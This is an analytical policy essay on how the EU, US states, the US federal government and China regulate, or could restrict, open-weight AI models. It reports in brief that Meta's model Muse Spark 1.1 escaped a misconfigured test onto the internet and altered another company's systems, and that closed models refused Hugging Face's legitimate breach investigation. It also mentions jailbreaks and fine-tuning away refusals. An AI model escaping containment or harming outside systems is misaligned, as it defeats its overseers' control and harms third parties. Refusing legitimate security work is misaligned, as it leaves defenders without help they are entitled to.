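From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. These audits could improve how companies test their models, but an audit may come months after a model's weights are released. For open models, an audit before each major release would be more useful.

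SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California can fine a developer that breaks its framework, but the law sets no level of danger above which a developer must keep its weights private. A developer could therefore publish a weak framework, follow it and release the model's weights.

### The federal review programme

In August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary safety review for highly capable models but had disclosed little about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excluded open-weight models, both American and Chinese. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He thinks the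 campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety reviews.

MacCarthy argues that an AI system can cause harm in ordinary use whether or not its weights are public. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the setup. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to review the first model but not the second, and this seems right. If anything, the second needs review more, because Meta will not be able to withdraw it once the weights are public.

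Reviewing an open model's safeguards can be useful even though people can remove them, because reviewers can also remove them and test what remains, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy defends such reviews on the grounds that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This argument is weaker because the company behind a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account.

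Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, expects open models to need different safety rules from closed ones. This is compatible with MacCarthy's view that the programme should include open models. Reviewers of a closed model can examine the whole service, including filters and monitoring, but for an open model they should assume that both are gone.

MacCarthy also argues that China would have a reason to negotiate shared safety rules if every model had to pass an American safety review to be sold in the US. Exempting open models gives up that leverage, because China's best models are mostly open. But the leverage depends on the US being willing to block a model that fails, and a voluntary programme gives the US no direct power to do so. MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only", though, because companies fear export controls or other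 retaliation if they refuse to cooperate.

Despite the exclusion, the US government's CAISI tested both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but neither developer had to pass those tests before publishing its weights.

### China regulates services more than files

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models, according to Özcan and colleagues. The rules mostly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and contain less about testing for unexpected abilities.

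The Measures cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API, but not companies that develop models without offering such a service. They therefore cover Moonshot's own chatbot, but probably not the release of a weights file for people abroad, at least by itself. A service provider must stop illegal content when it finds it, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a repeat, and act against users who break the law. Those duties make sense for a company that runs the model and can see what it produces.

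Official guidance goes a little further. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security, according to Tse and colleagues. TC260 also produced China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is guidance, not law, so developers cannot be fined for breaking it.

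Formal rules matter less in China than in Europe, because the Chinese government has other ways to influence companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing could stop a company from publishing weights by "legal or other means". Beijing let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs, so it evidently did not consider the risks of their models unacceptable.

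In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping supported both openness and control. He called for encouraging "open source and openness", a phrase that dates back to a 2017 government plan, which predates modern language models, though many people took it as approval of open weights. He next addressed ensuring security and controllability, and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

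Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown on open models. Running the best models privately takes expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to reach many Chinese citizens would have to do it on closely monitored platforms. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more likely reason. China also has reasons to allow open release, since open models have spread Chinese technology around the world and helped start-ups that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

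A week after Xi's speech, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentioned emerging reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of AI technology, including open weights. Uren thinks the government will not long tolerate increasingly powerful models with removable safeguards. The reports did not describe a rule in force, and Moonshot released K3's weights within days. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the following month.

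An export limit might keep a dangerous model from foreign attackers, but weights that anyone in China could download would be hard to keep there. To work, the limit would have to stop open publication altogether or restrict downloads to verified users.

### Who owes what when a stranger removes the safeguards?

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with $3\times10^{26}$ operations. It releases the weights in Europe, America and China through Hugging Face, under a permissive licence. A week later, a stranger trains the model over a weekend to stop refusing requests and uploads the new version for free.

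| Rules | What the company owes before or at release | What it owes after the change | What the stranger owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the Commission: notification, and work to assess and reduce systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents, and a new assessment if the old one no longer holds | Probably nothing |
| California's SB 53 | To the public: a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments | To the state: reports of critical incidents it discovers | Nothing |
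| Federal review | Nothing, if the reported exclusion still holds | Nothing | Nothing |
| China's Interim Measures | Probably nothing for publishing the file | Control of content on any public service it runs in China | The same, but only if the stranger opens such a service |

The company that released the model has most of the duties, although the stranger who altered it made it more dangerous. This is partly sensible, because regulators can find the company, and it knew someone would probably alter the model and could have tested for that. If it did test an altered copy and found the danger tolerable, the stranger's upload changes little, and the company mainly has to watch for incidents. If it assessed only the version that refuses harmful requests, its assessment was inadequate before the stranger did anything, and the Commission would have good grounds to act against it.

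In China, the law's effect depends on whether someone runs the altered model as a public service. Anyone who did so would have to control its content like any other provider, even if they had no part in training it. The European and Californian rules on model developers would barely apply to that person.

Developers owe these duties mostly to regulators or to the public in general. Someone whose bank account is emptied with the altered model's help cannot get compensation through the company's incident report and would have to sue under ordinary liability law.

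## Could a government restrict or ban open weights?

Current laws in the EU, the United States and China let developers publish a capable model's weights if they follow certain procedures. A government could instead forbid people to publish, host or use some models. In 2026 the US government briefly blocked foreigners from using two closed models and considered several measures against open Chinese models. A government can stop a developer in its own country from releasing weights, and it can make a foreign model harder to obtain and run. But the people it most wants to stop are the least likely to obey, and it can't recover copies that people already have.

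### What the US government has tried

Export controls restrict what goods and information may cross a border. Cremean (2026) describes controls under the Export Control Reform Act as central to US policy on AI exports. Under these rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides controlling chips, it required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source AI outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have loosened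 the controls on closed models too. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which nobody had enforced, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

The next attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A jailbreak prompted the requirement, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government, according to Techdirt.

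*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the controls on Anthropic's models as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. It reports that the administration then extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration had lifted the controls on Anthropic's models by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

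Officials were also considering measures against Chinese developers. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3's debut in July increased the pressure. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, using such chips in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

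Officials discussed some options short of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) mentions cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models, and limits on government purchasing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists harsher options, including an Entity List designation for Moonshot and an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The technology companies' open letter opposed broad restrictions, and Amodei, who didn't sign it, also rejected a ban.

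*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers over distillation by mid-October. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence law of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

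### What would a ban forbid?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answers depend largely on which act the government forbids. A ban on publishing weights would apply to a small number of known companies, and a ban on hosting them to perhaps a few dozen more. A ban on keeping or using weights would apply to anyone with a hard drive, and police could often enforce it only by searching private computers.

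A government would also have to define which models the ban covers. Suppose an American company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen and merges the result with Meta's Llama. If the ban covers every descendant of a Chinese model, this company breaks the law, perhaps without knowing where all its weights came from. But someone could evade a ban on only the original files by making a small change and uploading them under another name.

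The main tools differ in whom they affect:

| Measure | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Domestic developers, before they publish | Most foreign developers, and copies already public |
| Trade blacklist | A developer's purchases of American technology | Weights it has already published |
| Ban on use by domestic companies | Businesses that obey the law | Criminals and foreign users |
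| Duties on hosts | Large download sites and cloud companies | Foreign hosts, file-sharing and private machines |
| Chip controls | Training of future models, and large-scale hosting | Existing copies, and models trained on other chips |
| Action against distillation | Copying from closed models | A developer's own research, and outputs it has already collected |

### Controls on exporting weights

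US export rules generally don't cover freely available information. Cheung and Wang (2026) say in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China's support for open weights exploits the lack of US legal tools for regulating published weights. The US government could change its rules, and could even claim authority over foreign models trained on American chips, but it would still have few ways to force a company in Beijing to comply.

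Controls could work on an American developer before release, but they would leave little room for openness. A public download page can't reliably keep foreigners out, so a developer that needed a licence for each foreign recipient could no longer offer free downloads to the public. An article in Just Security similarly objects that developers would have to check users' identities, which would destroy the core of open access, and that Americans could still misuse the model at home.

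Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The computers needed to train a successor, or to run a very large model, are much better chokepoints than the published file, because anyone who has the file can share it.

### Blacklists, sanctions and bans on use

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself forbid Americans from downloading K3 from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a company's technology, but this probably describes the reaction of cautious corporate lawyers better than it describes the law. US rules already bar Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's best chips, so a listing would mostly cut Moonshot off from other American products and services.

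Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with Moonshot. According to Sharma, K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. If sanctions made such agreements illegal, large American hosts would have to drop K3 or breach its licence. A small company running its own copy would not need an agreement.

Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. One obstacle is the main US sanctions law, which bars the president from blocking imports of information and informational materials. Two federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether it covers model weights, but Moonshot's users would certainly argue that it does.

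An essay in Lawfare argues that blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions restrict what Chinese developers can obtain but do not reduce their incentives to release models. Chinese cities were competing to offer rewards, such as Beijing's computing vouchers, while Washington debated penalties.

A ban on use by private American companies is the worst targeted of these tools for preventing misuse. The Atlantic Council warns that it would hit the start-ups, scientists and researchers who regularly use open models, and recommends that governments "regulate conduct, not code". A ban on official use is better justified, because a government can choose its own software like any other customer and has secrets to protect. But removing DeepSeek from the Pentagon's computers does not stop a criminal from running it elsewhere.

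### Duties on hosts

MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment, and he argues that a government can enforce such a ban through the companies that store and run models. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law.

His argument is good for a model the size of K3, but much weaker for one that fits on a laptop, because the user needs a host only once, to download it.

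MacCarthy also recognises that American law can't easily reach data centres and customers abroad. He proposes working with China, which already helps US authorities pursue child pornography networks and online scam centres. Cooperation would help against dangers both governments fear, such as biological weapons, but it is harder to imagine for hacking models, since each government may want to keep good ones for itself.

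If hosts were liable for every Chinese model, they would remove thousands of harmless ones, since a host earns little from any single file and could lose a lot in court. A duty to remove specified dangerous models within a fixed time would do less damage. Even then, some customers would move to foreign hosts that keep fewer records, and American investigators would no longer be able to track them.

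### Chip controls

Chip controls are intended to slow the development of future models. For years, Chinese developers could avoid US restrictions by renting computers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it treats as having a high risk of diversion, but American companies there are exempt if they meet certain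 reporting requirements. Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand.

Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A simple calculation gives some idea of how much time that would buy. Suppose a new open model is $L$ months behind the best closed model when it appears, and the next open model arrives $T$ months later. The lag grows from $L$ to $L+T$ in between, so on average it is

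$$L+\frac{T}{2}$$

If $L$ is four months, doubling $T$ from six months to twelve raises the average lag from seven months to ten, and the lag just before each release from ten months to sixteen. This assumes that closed models improve steadily, that Moonshot's models are still four months behind at launch, and that no other open developer releases a comparable model in the meantime. Having fewer chips would probably make each new model weaker as well as later, but a rival with enough chips could undo the delay.

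Graylin and Rosenwasser think chip controls have a poor record, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. Chinese open-weight models also went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. But usage depends on price as well as capability, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese AI founders say a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States.

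The November rule covers computing for both training and running models, so it could also give Chinese companies more reason to publish weights and let others run their models. Chip controls could therefore delay Chinese models without making developers less willing to release them. The controls delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

### Limits on distillation

Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he considered fair.

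Closed-model companies can resist distillation themselves. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities in October and added several defences. One defence stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. It may also inconvenience honest developers who edit conversations to test their products.

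Such defences don't restrict open release. They might slow a Chinese developer that depends heavily on American models, but they can't remove what its existing models have learned or stop it from learning from other open models. Their effect is hard to predict because outsiders don't know how much of K3's ability came from Fable. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a pessimistic view of the companies' prospects because the government and American developers are now clamping down together.

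### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment protects speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which make people get official permission before they speak. If weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government controlled exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him, and two of the three judges held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also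 held that the First Amendment protects source code.

People often claim more for these cases than the courts decided. The court withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they could. The *Junger* judges sent their case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. Both rulings concerned source code, which people can read, and neither established that code readable only by a machine is speech.

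Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, builds on this difference by arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

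Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a claim to the strongest constitutional protection because they model expressive activity. The government would then have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and was no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that a model's outputs are communication between people. For instance, ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. But the article accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

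Rozenshtein's position seems stronger for the file itself, since people don't read trillions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers do learn from weights, so a court might protect researchers' sharing of them. Even then, the government could regulate what the file does. In 2001, an appeals court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but still upheld an order barring a website from posting it.

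In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok while it remained under Chinese control. The court relied on the government's concern about the data TikTok collected from some 170 million Americans. An open-weight model running on an American server need not send any data to its developer, so a ban on hosting K3 would need another justification, such as evidence that the model is dangerous.

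*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems wise, because if a court struck down a badly designed system, developers could publish all the weights it had blocked, and a later law could not undo their release.

The Supreme Court set out a standard model for procedural protections against censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film banned, and prove that the ban was justified. Under similar rules, an AI regulator might publish its danger limits in advance, have 30 days to test a model, and then need a judge's approval to block it for longer. Thorough tests can take more than 30 days, so the developer should have to submit the model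 well before its planned release.

### What would countries and companies lose?

A ban would affect many people who have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a Qwen-based model two days after the June directive. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* identifies six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, that build at least partly on models from France's Mistral.

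These projects can keep the weights they have, but the supply of new ones is uncertain even without American action. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* says the draft export controls that Beijing announced in October may signal a shift in its long-standing support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) warns that losing access could be even more devastating for start-ups and research institutions worldwide than for China's AI industry.

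The damage would depend on how hard it is to change models. For now, Sharma says, a ministry may be able to retrain on an American model within a few months, but switching will become more expensive as countries build up customised models, software and trained engineers for one model family. She compares this with replacing Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model should be much cheaper than replacing equipment on thousands of towers, but a hospital would still have to repeat its fine-tuning and safety tests.

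American restrictions can also push other countries towards China. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected the June directive to make much of the world somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. Another article in Just Security predicts the same effect from shutting down American open-weight development. Most governments and universities will build on whichever open models are available.

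The US government can sometimes pressure other countries over the models they use. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Such episodes may limit China's influence, but they also give governments a reason not to depend on the United States. A country that builds on both American and Chinese models, as Southeast Asia's main regional projects do, is less exposed to either country.

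### Is a leaky barrier worth having?

MacCarthy likens the claim that only criminals would use banned models to the claim that only outlaws would have guns if guns were banned. Governments ban guns and child pornography even though some people disobey. He expects a ban on dangerous models to drive them underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as other illegal goods. But Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

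How well a ban would work depends on whom it is meant to stop. It would probably deter many teenagers who want to make fake nude pictures of classmates, because they won't search obscure sites or risk arrest. It would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. A ransomware gang is in between, since it may get the weights but still need a host willing to run a large model.

The comparison with guns also supports MacCarthy's case less than he suggests. Each illegal gun has to be supplied separately, and each one police seize reduces the number in circulation. One copy of a model can be duplicated for any number of criminals, and seizing it leaves the duplicates in use. Banning an already published model is therefore most useful against harms that grow with the number of casual users, and least useful where a single skilled group could cause a catastrophe.

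Delaying a model's release can be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the model, especially because it gives people time to repair software. But a government usually has to act before the weights are public. The US government can delay a release by Meta but not one by Moonshot, a Chinese company, so a ban on American releases would leave the best Chinese models available.

A broad ban on Chinese models would also take a useful tool away from some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in after closed models refused its requests. Under a ban on commercial use, Hugging Face would have had to find another model or break the law while its systems were under attack. The government could exempt approved security teams, but Hugging Face would have needed approval before the break-in began.
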